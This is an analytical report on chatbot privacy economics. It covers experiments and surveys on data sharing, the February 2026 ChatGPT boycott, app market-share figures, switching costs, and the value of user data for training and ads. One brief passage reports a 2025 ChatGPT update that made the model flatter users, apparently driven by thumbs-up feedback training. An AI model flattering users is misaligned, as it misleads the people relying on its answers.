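In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can't tell how risky it is to share their data. Their experiment involved 610 people and small amounts of real money, with 50 "coins" worth $1.

Participants in a simulated online store could earn 20 coins from a standard basket of products or 35 from one that an AI system personalised for them. To get the personalised basket, they had to share either demographic data (gender, age and income range) or preference data, such as their attitude to risk. That data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would raise a later price by 30 coins.

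The researchers told about half of the participants that the chance of a leak was 30%, and told the others only that it was between 10% and 50%. Each half included a comparison group that handed over demographic data and faced the same chance of paying 30 coins more, but a lottery rather than a leak determined whether they paid. Comparing the groups shows whether people dislike a leak for reasons other than the money.

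Someone who cared only about average earnings had no reason to refuse personalisation. At a 30% risk, the expected cost was 9 coins, which left 26 coins, compared with 20 for the standard basket. Even at a 50% risk, the two baskets paid the same on average.

When people knew the risk, about half chose personalisation, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When the risk was uncertain, 56% of the lottery group chose it, compared with 42% of those whose preferences might be leaked and 34% of those whose demographic data might be leaked. The difference between 42% and 34% could be due to chance. The difference between a leak and a lottery is better supported, especially for demographic data.

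People therefore seem to tolerate a definite privacy risk better than a vague one, even when the definite risk equals the midpoint of the vague range. Many chatbot policies leave the risk vague by saying that staff "may" read conversations without saying how often. If staff read one chat in 100,000, a company might attract more users by publishing that figure, provided that users believed it.

Erlei and colleagues also let participants bid for a privacy label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Participants therefore had nothing to gain from bidding more or less than the label was worth to them. The best bid was never more than 15 coins, because anyone could avoid the risk by taking the standard basket and giving up 15 coins.

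People who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had refused it bid 13.6. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people who accept a risk should pay less to remove it. They conclude that users value certainty so much that they will overpay for it.

The bids are weaker evidence about privacy than they appear. The maximum bid was 30, so a confused participant who picked the middle of the scale would have bid 15. Bids were also similar in the lottery groups, where people bid to avoid a random charge and no leak was possible. Privacy made a clearer difference after the researchers revealed what had happened and let people change their bids. Those who learned of a leak raised their bids by about three coins, while those who lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

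Three coins are worth six cents. The label in the experiment was always right, so a buyer who knows that a real privacy label might be wrong, as Microsoft's label for Copilot on Google Play appears to be, should value it less.

### What people would share for a better chatbot

Companies often ask for data instead of money. Gemini, for instance, can give more personal answers if it has access to Gmail. Tran and colleagues asked their 300 ChatGPT users in 2025 how willing they would be to make such a trade. On this scale, 0 means strong disagreement, 50 is neutral and 100 is strong agreement:

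| Data a chatbot could use | In exchange for more personalised answers | In exchange for a $200-a-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |
| Device data and apps | 21.4 | 26.7 |

On average, people would let a chatbot use their past chats but not their searches, email or devices, even though they considered chatbot conversations more sensitive than email. This may be because the chatbot company already has the chats, while access to email would give it something new. The offer of an expensive subscription made little difference to what people would share.

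People were also reluctant to let their chats be used elsewhere. They rated using chat history to improve search results and product recommendations at about 47, close to neutral, but rated using it to make their social media posts more popular at only 27. Meta's use of AI chats to personalise Facebook and Instagram seems to go against this preference, although Tran and colleagues didn't ask about that exact practice.

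These are averages, and the answers varied widely. Some people would clearly let a chatbot read their email in exchange for a $200 plan. A company that wants to build an assistant with access to everything can start with them.

In the main part of the survey, Tran and colleagues tested a theory called contextual integrity. According to this theory, whether sharing information violates someone's privacy depends on the setting in which they gave it, who receives it and the terms on which it is shared. A patient may be happy for a hospital to have a medical detail but object if an insurer gets it. The researchers showed each person 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. They randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had agreed.

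Who received the data and what they used it for made no detectable difference. People objected about as much to a hospital receiving it as to an insurance company or a big technology firm, and about as much to research as to advertising. How the data was handled mattered more. Failing to tell users about the collection lowered the score by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale of appropriateness, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.0. Telling people that their data had been collected worked about as well as asking for their consent.

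Those effects are small. Better procedures made sharing less objectionable, but even when a hospital received chats with the user's consent and without identifying details, the estimated average score was only 41, on the disapproving side of neutral.

### People who stay away

Privacy could also affect competition by bringing in people who don't use chatbots. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults. Pew recruits its participants at random, so its figures are a better guide to the whole population than those from an online panel. Pew conducted the survey in February 2026 and used it again for an analysis published on October 9, according to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026).

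Pew found that 51% of adults never use chatbots. It asked them about five possible reasons, and they could give more than one:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

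About 28% of all American adults give privacy as a major reason for not using chatbots, but a convincing privacy promise probably wouldn't win most of them over. At least 14% of non-users gave both privacy and lack of interest as major reasons, and the true overlap is likely to be larger. Someone who has no use for a chatbot can say that privacy worries them too, and would still have no use for one if that worry were removed.

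Only 21% of non-users, or about 11% of all adults, said they were at least somewhat likely to try a chatbot in the next year. The people in this group who are holding back because of privacy would be the easiest for a company with a strong privacy claim to win, but Pew doesn't report how many there are.

Privacy concerns can also keep existing users from using AI for particular tasks. When Zou asked people why they didn't use AI for personal advice, the most common reason was concern about data use. For companionship it was distrust, and for coding it was cost. A better privacy promise might therefore lead people who already use an assistant for spreadsheets to ask it about their marriage too.

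### Does lack of information explain the privacy paradox?

The privacy paradox looks less strange if people don't know what companies do with their chats. Zou favours this explanation, and it fits well with users' failure to opt out of training. On ChatGPT, opting out takes about a minute. If avoiding training is worth $2.97 a month, opting out is worth about $36 a year. Even at half that value, it's hard to see why someone who knew about the switch and believed it worked would leave it on.

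Many people don't know about chatbots' privacy controls or misunderstand them. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes a survey by Malki and colleagues in which people made little use of the controls and were wrong about what opting out and deleting would do. Kwesi and colleagues showed people a one-sentence description of a training opt-out, and some still couldn't tell whether the training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's.

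Some evidence also suggests that information can change what people do. In the small study *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a chatbot with a built-in privacy panel. Seven said afterwards that they had become more careful about what they typed. But they were talking to the researchers who had just given them the tool, and people in that position tend to give agreeable answers.

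Lack of information is a much weaker explanation for why people confide in chatbots. Tran and colleagues' participants didn't, on average, believe their chats would stay private, giving that statement 40 out of 100. Nearly half still discussed their health with ChatGPT, and 27% used it for mental health support. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots in group chats, where even users who were highly aware of the bots' access to data typically kept using them because they found them useful.

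There may be no paradox for these people. A man can worry about who will read his message about headaches and still decide that a quick answer is worth the risk. His concern reflects how much he dislikes the risk, but his decision also depends on what he gets in return.

Resignation is another explanation, and more information could make it worse. Kwesi and colleagues found that 17% of their participants believed no control would really protect them. One said, "Protection is just a word, not a guarantee." Of the nine controls in the study, the training opt-out did the least to make people feel protected. Some participants had not considered that a company might train on their chats until they read about the opt-out. The study compared each control with the ability to delete a conversation, so the opt-out may still be better than no control. But a company that advertises it may alarm people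 who had never thought about training. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots and found that they chose carefully what to share, but many felt uncertain or powerless about what the company did with it.

Erlei and colleagues' results help to explain why ignorance can make some people cautious and leave others unconcerned. Their participants knew that a leak was possible but not how likely it was, and this made them more cautious. Many chatbot users may not have thought about training or human review at all, and so see no reason to be cautious. A vague warning could therefore put people off a product they would have used happily if they had known either nothing about the risk or exactly how large it was.

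A fairly simple experiment could measure how much of the paradox comes from ignorance. Researchers would tell a random half of a large group of users whether their assistant trains on chats and how to stop it. A month later, they would check everyone's settings and ask which subjects they had discussed. If ignorance is the main problem, many more of the informed users should have opted out. If people confide in chatbots because the answers are worth the risk, both groups should still be discussing private subjects such as their health.

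## Whether users change products over privacy

Real events can partly substitute for such an experiment. Several times since 2021, a company has publicly changed its terms or conduct, and data firms have estimated what users did next. But other things always changed at the same time, and some users who leave during a week of bad headlines return within a month.

### The weekend of February 28, 2026

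The biggest case began as a dispute over military contracts. The US Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday, February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, worth up to $200 million according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Over the weekend, people on Reddit and X urged each other to "Cancel ChatGPT", and some posted guides to moving to Claude.

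Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. They show how much each American figure changed from the day before:

| | Friday, Feb 27 | Saturday, Feb 28 | Sunday, Mar 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Not given | +295% | Not given |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not given | −13% | −5% |
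| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude ranked 124th in the US App Store on January 28. It reached first place on February 28 and was still there on March 3, with ChatGPT second. On March 2, it passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time. That day Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed its announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

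### What a 295% rise means

A 295% rise means that about four times as many Americans deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. The number could have risen from 10,000 to 39,500, or from 100,000 to 395,000. Lee doesn't give the figure for either day, so readers can't work out how many people left.

Lee compares the 295% with a usual figure of 9%, which is also a day-to-day change in uninstalls, averaged over the previous 30 days, not the share of users who leave. Uninstalls can't have been growing steadily by 9% a day, because they would then have multiplied by 13 in a month. Daily percentage changes that rise and fall usually average more than zero. If uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average about +8% despite no overall change.

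Lee also reports that average daily uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 were about three times the average for the previous 30 days. This figure is more useful because it doesn't depend on whether Friday happened to be quiet. But deleting an app doesn't close an account or cancel a subscription, and someone who deletes it can keep using the website.

The other changes look smaller when combined. ChatGPT's downloads rose on Friday before falling, so Sunday's total was only about 6% lower than Thursday's. Claude's downloads roughly doubled between Thursday and Saturday, but from a low base, since ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger. Some of the fall in ChatGPT's daily users may reflect the weekend, when fewer people are at work. Lee also reports that visits to ChatGPT's website were down 17% on "the previous week", but this compares a Sunday with a Monday.

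QuitGPT, the campaign behind much of the boycott, claimed 2.5 million signatures. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, compares this with ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. Even if every signer had used ChatGPT and stopped, it would have lost less than 0.3% of them. He also considers a much worse scenario for OpenAI, in which 10 million people leave and 5% of them had been paying $20 a month. OpenAI would then lose $10 million a month, or about 0.4% of its 2026 revenue target.

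### Other reasons to leave

Surveillance was the issue in the Pentagon dispute closest to privacy, but the dispute was about what the military could do with the models, not what a chatbot company does with its users' chats. Altman also said that OpenAI's agreement included the ban on domestic mass surveillance that Anthropic had demanded. People who left ChatGPT over surveillance must have disbelieved him, not heard him, or objected to his signing at all.

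Others had reasons unrelated to privacy. Some objected to AI weapons, and the United States attacked Iran on the same Saturday that uninstalls jumped. Party politics mattered too. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people cited a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group as a reason for leaving. QuitGPT started in January, before OpenAI had signed anything with the Pentagon.

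Claude was also growing quickly before the dispute. *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026) gives estimates from Appfigures, another app-data company. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in mid-January to 116,000 when Anthropic began teasing its commercials in early February, more than 170,000 on the day of the Super Bowl, and 225,000 on February 17. The app's daily revenue doubled. In the week of the game, Claude's downloads had risen 211% since mid-January, while those of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had fallen.

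The commercials are arguably a better test of a privacy claim than the Pentagon dispute, because they attacked ads in chatbots and did not involve weapons or the president. Ariel concludes that the no-ads message worked, and it may have. But most Americans had barely heard of Claude, and a funny Super Bowl commercial about almost anything would have brought in some of them. There is little sign that the message put people off ChatGPT, whose downloads were only 2% lower.

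Finally, Anthropic had just released a free feature for importing memory from other assistants, which would make it easier for people who were already angry with OpenAI to leave.

The app-data company Apptopia has given two rather different accounts of Claude's rise in its monthly briefs. The March edition of *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) credits mainly product improvements and app-install campaigns, because Claude had been climbing steadily since late January. A month later, Claude's daily US users had grown by 167%, and Tom Grant, Apptopia's head of research, said in the April brief that this "looks like a step function, not a trend line". That description fits a sudden event better than gradual improvement.

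The dispute almost certainly brought people to Claude, given how sharply downloads rose as the news broke. It is unknown how many of them came because of privacy. A survey of people who switched that week would help answer this, and comparing uninstalls in Republican and Democratic areas could at least show how much party loyalty mattered.

### Claude and ChatGPT after March

Claude's lead in the App Store was short. By March 9 ChatGPT was back in first place, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026). But a ranking reflects recent downloads, and Claude kept gaining users for months after it lost the top position. The next table shows Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily chatbot users on American phones:

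| 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | Nearly 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |
| May | About 17% | Not given |
| July | 16.6% | Not given |
| August | 14.4% | Not given |

Apptopia added Meta AI to its comparison in the summer, which lowered the other apps' shares for July and August. Meta AI had 17.7% of daily users in August, and without it Claude's share that month would have been about 17.5%.

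ChatGPT's share fell by about 3.3 percentage points in March, the month of the boycott. It had fallen by about the same amount in February, almost all of it before the Pentagon deal, and it fell by 0.6 points in April. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share had already dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. A boycott that drove large numbers of people away should have made the decline steeper for a while, but the monthly figures don't show this.

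Claude's growth eventually stalled. Apptopia reported in its September brief that Claude's daily US users in August were 12.4% below their June peak and its downloads were 57% below March. Overall chatbot use also fell that month, but more slowly. Visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then levelled off at around 950 million from May, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). The share of new users still visiting after six months rose from 25% to 45%.

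Claude's users were also unusually willing to pay. Alberto notes that Anthropic's paid subscriptions more than doubled between the start of 2026 and early March, a period that includes the Super Bowl. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's finding that 13% of Claude's users paid for a plan, the highest rate among the assistants it studied. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), the app brought in $2.76 per American user in May 2026, up from under 50 cents the previous September. In a November ranking from Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), Claude's app had 8% as many users as ChatGPT's but took in 21.8% as much money, about 2.7 times as much per user.

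People who pay for Claude may well care more about privacy than the average user, but coding explains their choice at least as well. Programmers get a lot of work out of a subscription, and Zou's survey found Claude much stronger in coding than in personal conversation.

### Why market-share figures disagree

Depending on the source, ChatGPT either lost its majority in 2026 or still had four-fifths of the market:

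| What the source counts | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily app users in the US (Apptopia) | April | 38.1% | About 25% | 13.1% |
| People using the app or website (Sensor Tower) | End of May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website visits worldwide (Similarweb) | May | About 53% | 27–28% | Close to 9% |
| Website and app sessions, six services (Graphite) | September | More than 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

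The third row comes from Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) and the last from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things. If ten people each open ChatGPT eight times a day and five of them also open Claude once, ChatGPT's share is 67% counted by users (10 of 15) and 94% counted by sessions (80 of 85). Both figures are correct, but only the session share would change if all ten people halved their use of ChatGPT.

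The sources also measure different kinds of use. Website counts leave out apps, and only 17% of AI use is on the web, according to Seorce's *Is AI Killing Google Search?*, a marketing firm's summary of Graphite's research. Similarweb's figures for Gemini's site exclude the Gemini features inside Google Search, and those for Claude's site exclude programmers who use Claude Code from a terminal. All of these companies also extrapolate from samples. The OECD.AI team, which used Similarweb's data for *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, warns that the panel and the modelling can both introduce bias.

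A product can lose market share without losing users. ChatGPT's website visits stayed roughly flat in the year to May 2026 while the whole category grew by 70%. Its app reached a billion monthly users that May, three months after the boycott began. ChatGPT lost 23 points of web share over the year. Similarweb attributes only about seven of them to Claude's growth, and Gemini took most of the rest. Few people would call Gemini the more private choice, since its users have to give up their saved chats to keep their conversations from being used for training.

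A random-sample survey is the best starting point for comparing how many people used each chatbot before and after the boycott. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and 6% used Claude. Pew collected those answers between February 17 and 23, just before the boycott, so repeating the question would show how many people had taken up Claude since, but not why.

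### Claude after its own privacy change

If privacy drew people to Claude, a weaker privacy position should have driven some users away. Anthropic had weakened its position six months earlier, in August 2025, when it announced that it would start training on consumer chats by default. Existing users were unlikely to miss the change, because they had to answer a pop-up by October 8 and, as Wheeler notes, also got an email.

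Similarweb estimated monthly visits, in millions, to Claude's website and those of two rivals:

| 2025 | August | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 148 | 157 | 197 | 180 | 173 |
| ChatGPT | 5,847 | 5,904 | 6,166 | 5,845 | 5,518 |
| Perplexity | 148 | 170 | 219 | 189 | 180 |

Visits to Claude rose by 6% in September, while users were deciding, and by another 25% in October, the month of the deadline. By December they had fallen 12% from October's level. Over the same two months, visits to ChatGPT fell by 11% and visits to Perplexity by 18% without a similar change, so Claude's decline is weak evidence of a delayed reaction. Compared with August, Claude's visits in December were up 16% and ChatGPT's were down 6%.

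Spending on the app doesn't suggest that users left in large numbers either. Appfigures estimates that Anthropic's monthly revenue from the app, after app store fees, grew from $2.1 million in March 2025 to $6.2 million in December.

New products may have hidden some departures. Similarweb credits October's jump to Skills, a feature that lets Claude carry out more complicated tasks, and to a new model, Haiku 4.5. Without them, total visits might have fallen. The total also includes any users who came back only to export old chats and leave.

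Still, few people probably left. Anyone who objected to training could turn it off with one click, so even very private people had little reason to leave. They also had no obvious alternative, because ChatGPT and Gemini already trained on chats by default. The episode is therefore better evidence of how well an opt-out keeps customers than of whether they care about privacy. Removing the opt-out would be a much harder test of whether they care.

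It is also easy to cite privacy as an explanation for usage figures after the fact. Similarweb's *Top AI Tools by Web and App Usage (August 2025 Data)* (2025) suggested that European privacy concerns might explain Claude's growth of almost 19% that August. It offered no evidence, and growth continued after Anthropic dropped the privacy default that had made Claude distinctive.

### DeepSeek in 2025

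The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its free app soon topped the US App Store. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored personal data in China. Regulators and security researchers issued warnings, and several governments restricted the app. Visits to DeepSeek's website still more than doubled, from 278 million in January to 615 million in February.

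They then fell every month until August, when they reached 319 million. The app had 49 million monthly users in August, 10 million fewer than three months earlier. It was downloaded 2.6 million times that month, compared with 55 million for ChatGPT. Apptopia counted 179,000 daily users in the United States in September 2025 and 114,000 the following March.

Warnings about DeepSeek's privacy were loudest when its use was growing fastest, so the timing of the later decline doesn't fit a simple reaction to them. Novelty is a more likely cause of both the rise and the decline, and rivals soon released stronger models. Privacy concerns may have made the decline steeper, particularly in the United States, but government restrictions would have reduced use even among people who weren't worried.

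DeepSeek's case is also complicated because anyone may download its models, so other companies can run them on their own servers. A user who liked R1 but didn't want to send data to China could use it through an American host. Similarweb would count that person as a loss for DeepSeek's website, even though they had rejected only the company's data handling and still used its model.

### WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram in 2021

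The clearest earlier example of people switching products over a privacy policy comes from messaging. In early January 2021, WhatsApp told users to accept new terms by February 8 or lose access. Many wrongly believed the terms would let Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, read their messages. Personal messages stayed end-to-end encrypted, and the changes mostly concerned messages to businesses.

Sensor Tower estimated at the time that people downloaded Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit, 17.8 million times in the week after the announcement, up from 285,000 the week before. Telegram's downloads doubled to 15.7 million. WhatsApp's fell from 12.7 million to 10.6 million, and the company postponed its deadline to May.

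This episode also had confounders. Elon Musk told his followers to use Signal. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, the large social networks banned Donald Trump and many of his supporters, some of whom moved to Telegram. Even so, privacy was a much more central issue than it was in February 2026.

Many people who left WhatsApp didn't get better protection. Telegram doesn't encrypt ordinary chats end to end by default, so its servers can process messages that WhatsApp's can't. People reacted to what they had heard about the policy, which was worse than the policy itself. Most of them also kept WhatsApp, which had about two billion users at the time and passed three billion in 2025.

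A messaging app is especially hard to leave because its replacement is useless unless friends and family move too, whereas a chatbot user can switch alone. If network effects were the only thing keeping people on WhatsApp, ChatGPT should have lost a much larger share of its users in 2026 than WhatsApp did in 2021.

### Switching costs and second assistants

Switching chatbots has other drawbacks. Someone who leaves ChatGPT may lose years of saved conversations, stored details about their job and family, and any files or connected services they have set up. They also have to learn what the new assistant is good at.

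The time and convenience lost in switching can easily outweigh a modest preference for privacy. Suppose a person values that loss at $50, an invented figure. Participants in Zou's experiment would pay $2.97 a month to keep their chats out of training, so switching would take about 17 months to be worthwhile, and only if the new company didn't train on chats. They would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, which would justify switching in less than five months, but the main rivals don't offer that either.

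Memory import makes switching products easier, but it is awkward for anyone leaving over privacy because it gives a second company a summary of the user's life, while the first still has the original until the user deletes it.

Heavy users of AI apps have the most to lose, and they rarely leave. Apptopia's May brief found that almost none of them stopped altogether from one month to the next, whereas half of light users did. About a quarter of people who had stopped came back each month. A boycott among light users is therefore hard to see, because someone who quits in protest looks the same as someone who got bored, and may return just as quickly.

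Many people avoid the choice by adding a second assistant. How many depends on the definition:

- Zou found that 43% of people deliberately used different assistants for different tasks, on any device.
- About one in five chatbot users had more than one of the apps installed in early 2026, according to Alberto.
- Only 14% of Americans who use chatbot apps used two or more of them regularly in the second quarter, meaning that they opened each at least five times in a month. This comes from the July edition of Apptopia's brief.
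- In 2025, 9% of consumers paid for more than one of four leading AI products, according to the investment firm a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025).

Most of Claude's new users also use ChatGPT. Apptopia reported in its June brief that 65.8% of Claude's app users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. If the boycott had mainly led people to quit ChatGPT for Claude, that share should have fallen. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers.

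People can use a product less without giving it up, so user counts can miss a drop in use. In July, Apptopia studied users of one chatbot who downloaded another. In three of the four pairings, they spent more time in their original app over the next 30 days. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. They still count as ChatGPT users, and as subscribers if they pay.

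Privacy could easily account for part of that 13.5%, if some people took their most sensitive questions to Claude and kept ChatGPT for the rest. OpenAI could find out how common this is by checking whether the share of health conversations fell after February 28, but that would require analysing the chats of the people who stayed.

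## The value of collecting more data, and the disputes it causes between platforms

Conversations can help an AI company train better models, tailor its answers, discourage users from leaving and sell ads. Few users seem to leave a chatbot over privacy, so a company that collects less data gives up some of these benefits and gains few customers in return.

In the summer of 2026, two of the largest AI companies moved to collect more user data. In July, Google said it would train its AI on photos and other material people upload through Search unless they opt out, according to Axios. In August, OpenAI announced Computer History, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. Google will get a little data from almost everyone who uploads something, which suits training, while OpenAI will get much more from each person who agrees, which is more useful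 for helping that person.

### What real conversations add to a model

One way to estimate the value of extra training data is a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models and found that a model's prediction error was roughly:

E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. If users' chats add 5% to the text a company already has, the last term falls by about 1.4% (1.05^0.28 is about 1.014) and the other two stay the same. By this measure, a company loses very little by giving up the chats.

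The formula treats all text of a given kind as equally useful, but chats, unlike books and websites, show what people want from a chatbot and where its answers fail. Some of the best public evidence that such information is useful comes from the coding tool Cursor, which reported in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted or ignored its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

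Cursor got unusually clear feedback because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. But a chatbot user who asks about headaches and then closes the app may have found an answer or given up. Feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and later said that a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

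Anthropic's history also suggests that a company can do without most of this material. Claude was already one of the leading coding models before Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in 2025. But Anthropic gave up a privacy position that some customers valued in order to get those chats, so it presumably expected them to be worth something.

The default setting largely determines how much data a company gets. Hawkins (2026), in *New Twitch Controversy Proves One Big Thing About AI*, reports that the streaming service Twitch began letting Amazon, its owner, train AI on streamers' content unless they opted out. Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, said, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt-in." To use an invented figure, if only 5% of people ever changed a setting, an opt-out default would provide data from 95% of them and an opt-in default from 5%, so opt-out would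 cover 19 times as many people.

Minton couldn't say what would happen when a streamer who had opted out appeared in someone else's stream. Google's use of Search uploads raises the same problem, because a photo can show a person who never used the service and has no setting to change.

### Personalisation and memory

Personal data improves a service less when users already tell it what they want, as they do when they type a search. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Alibaba's shopping app stopped using personal data to choose homepage recommendations for a random group of customers. Clicks and purchases from those recommendations both fell by well over half. *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning* (Yoganarasimhan, 2020) found a much smaller effect on a search engine, where using people's histories increased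 clicks on the top result by 3.5%.

A shopper who searches has said what they want, unlike one who has just opened the homepage. Most chatbot questions are more like searches, and often much more detailed, so a company that doesn't keep data about its users may answer them almost as well. Personal data should matter more for an assistant that offers help before anyone asks. Computer History could be valuable for this because it would let ChatGPT draw on work the user never described in a chat.

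There is no good estimate of how many people stay with a chatbot to keep its memory, but an older case shows that switching costs can be worth money to a company. Until 1993, American businesses that changed telephone company had to give up their toll-free numbers. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (Viard, 2007) found that as the end of this restriction approached, AT&T cut prices on contracts that included toll-free service, relative to those that didn't.

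A user can replace a chatbot's memory more easily than a business can replace a telephone number printed on a thousand lorries, because the user can import the memory or tell the new assistant the main facts again.

Collecting personal details can also make it easier to collect more. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios that a system with a lot of information about someone can make "escalating requests for private details in a way that feels natural".

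A company that kept memory on the user's device could still personalise its answers, but it would give up the chance to use that memory for training and advertising.

### What targeted ads are worth

An Apple privacy rule led to the best-known measure of what tracking is worth to an advertising company. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. In February 2022 Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in sales that year, or about 8% of its 2021 revenue.

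Meta recovered quickly. Its revenue fell by only 1% in 2022 and then rose by 16% in 2023, even though most iPhone users could still refuse tracking. Meta had rebuilt its ad system to rely more on AI and on what people did in its own apps. The $10 billion may therefore be a better measure of the cost of losing data suddenly than of the cost of doing without it permanently.

Academic estimates differ even more. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting sold for 52% less on an ad exchange than ads shown to similar people who hadn't. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) found that one large media company earned only about 4% more from an ad on its sites when a tracking cookie was available. The value of tracking depends on the seller,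 so a chatbot company shouldn't assume it will get the higher figure.

Chatbots may need tracking less than most websites do. Someone who asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy has already told OpenAI which ad to show, and past conversations can improve the match only slightly. In late August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about 83 cents per weekly user, although many of those users saw no ads. Revenue was growing fast, so dropping targeting may cost OpenAI much more in a few years.

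Meta has chosen to use more data. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* compared versions of Facebook's policy and found that, besides starting to use AI chats for these purposes, Facebook had expanded what it collects about people's activity outside Meta's products and removed its explanation of the information it uses to decide which ads to show.

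### Meta's terms for business websites

In October 2026 Meta's effort to collect more data brought it into conflict with its business customers. Its proposed commercial terms concerned companies' websites rather than users' conversations, but Meta was again asking for data as a condition of using a service that would be hard to leave.

Meta's commercial terms in force dated from March 2024 and did not mention crawling (using software to visit and copy web pages automatically). According to *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026), a separate set of terms already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites. The new clause would have extended this to any business that used Meta's products, even one that had a Facebook page but never bought an ad.

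The terms would have let Meta use what it found to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*). They were due to take effect on October 30, and continuing to use a business account would have counted as accepting them.

Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reported on the clause on October 15. The next day, Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products", according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026). Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites and that the update was "not about scraping news sites".

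*Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) cites legal experts who thought Meta's revised terms still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, said the phrase about developing business products was "still broad enough to drive a truck through".

On October 22 the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for more than 2,000 American publishers, asked Mark Zuckerberg to withdraw the terms. In *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), the group's president, Danielle Coffey, argued that publishers could refuse the terms only by giving up Meta's audience. She said Meta could use their journalism to build products that competed with them for readers and advertisers, and could take for free what other AI companies pay to license. She also objected to a line that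 would have let Meta create "test credentials", because Meta could use such accounts to get past registration pages. Meta declined to say whether it would also use them to get past paywalls.

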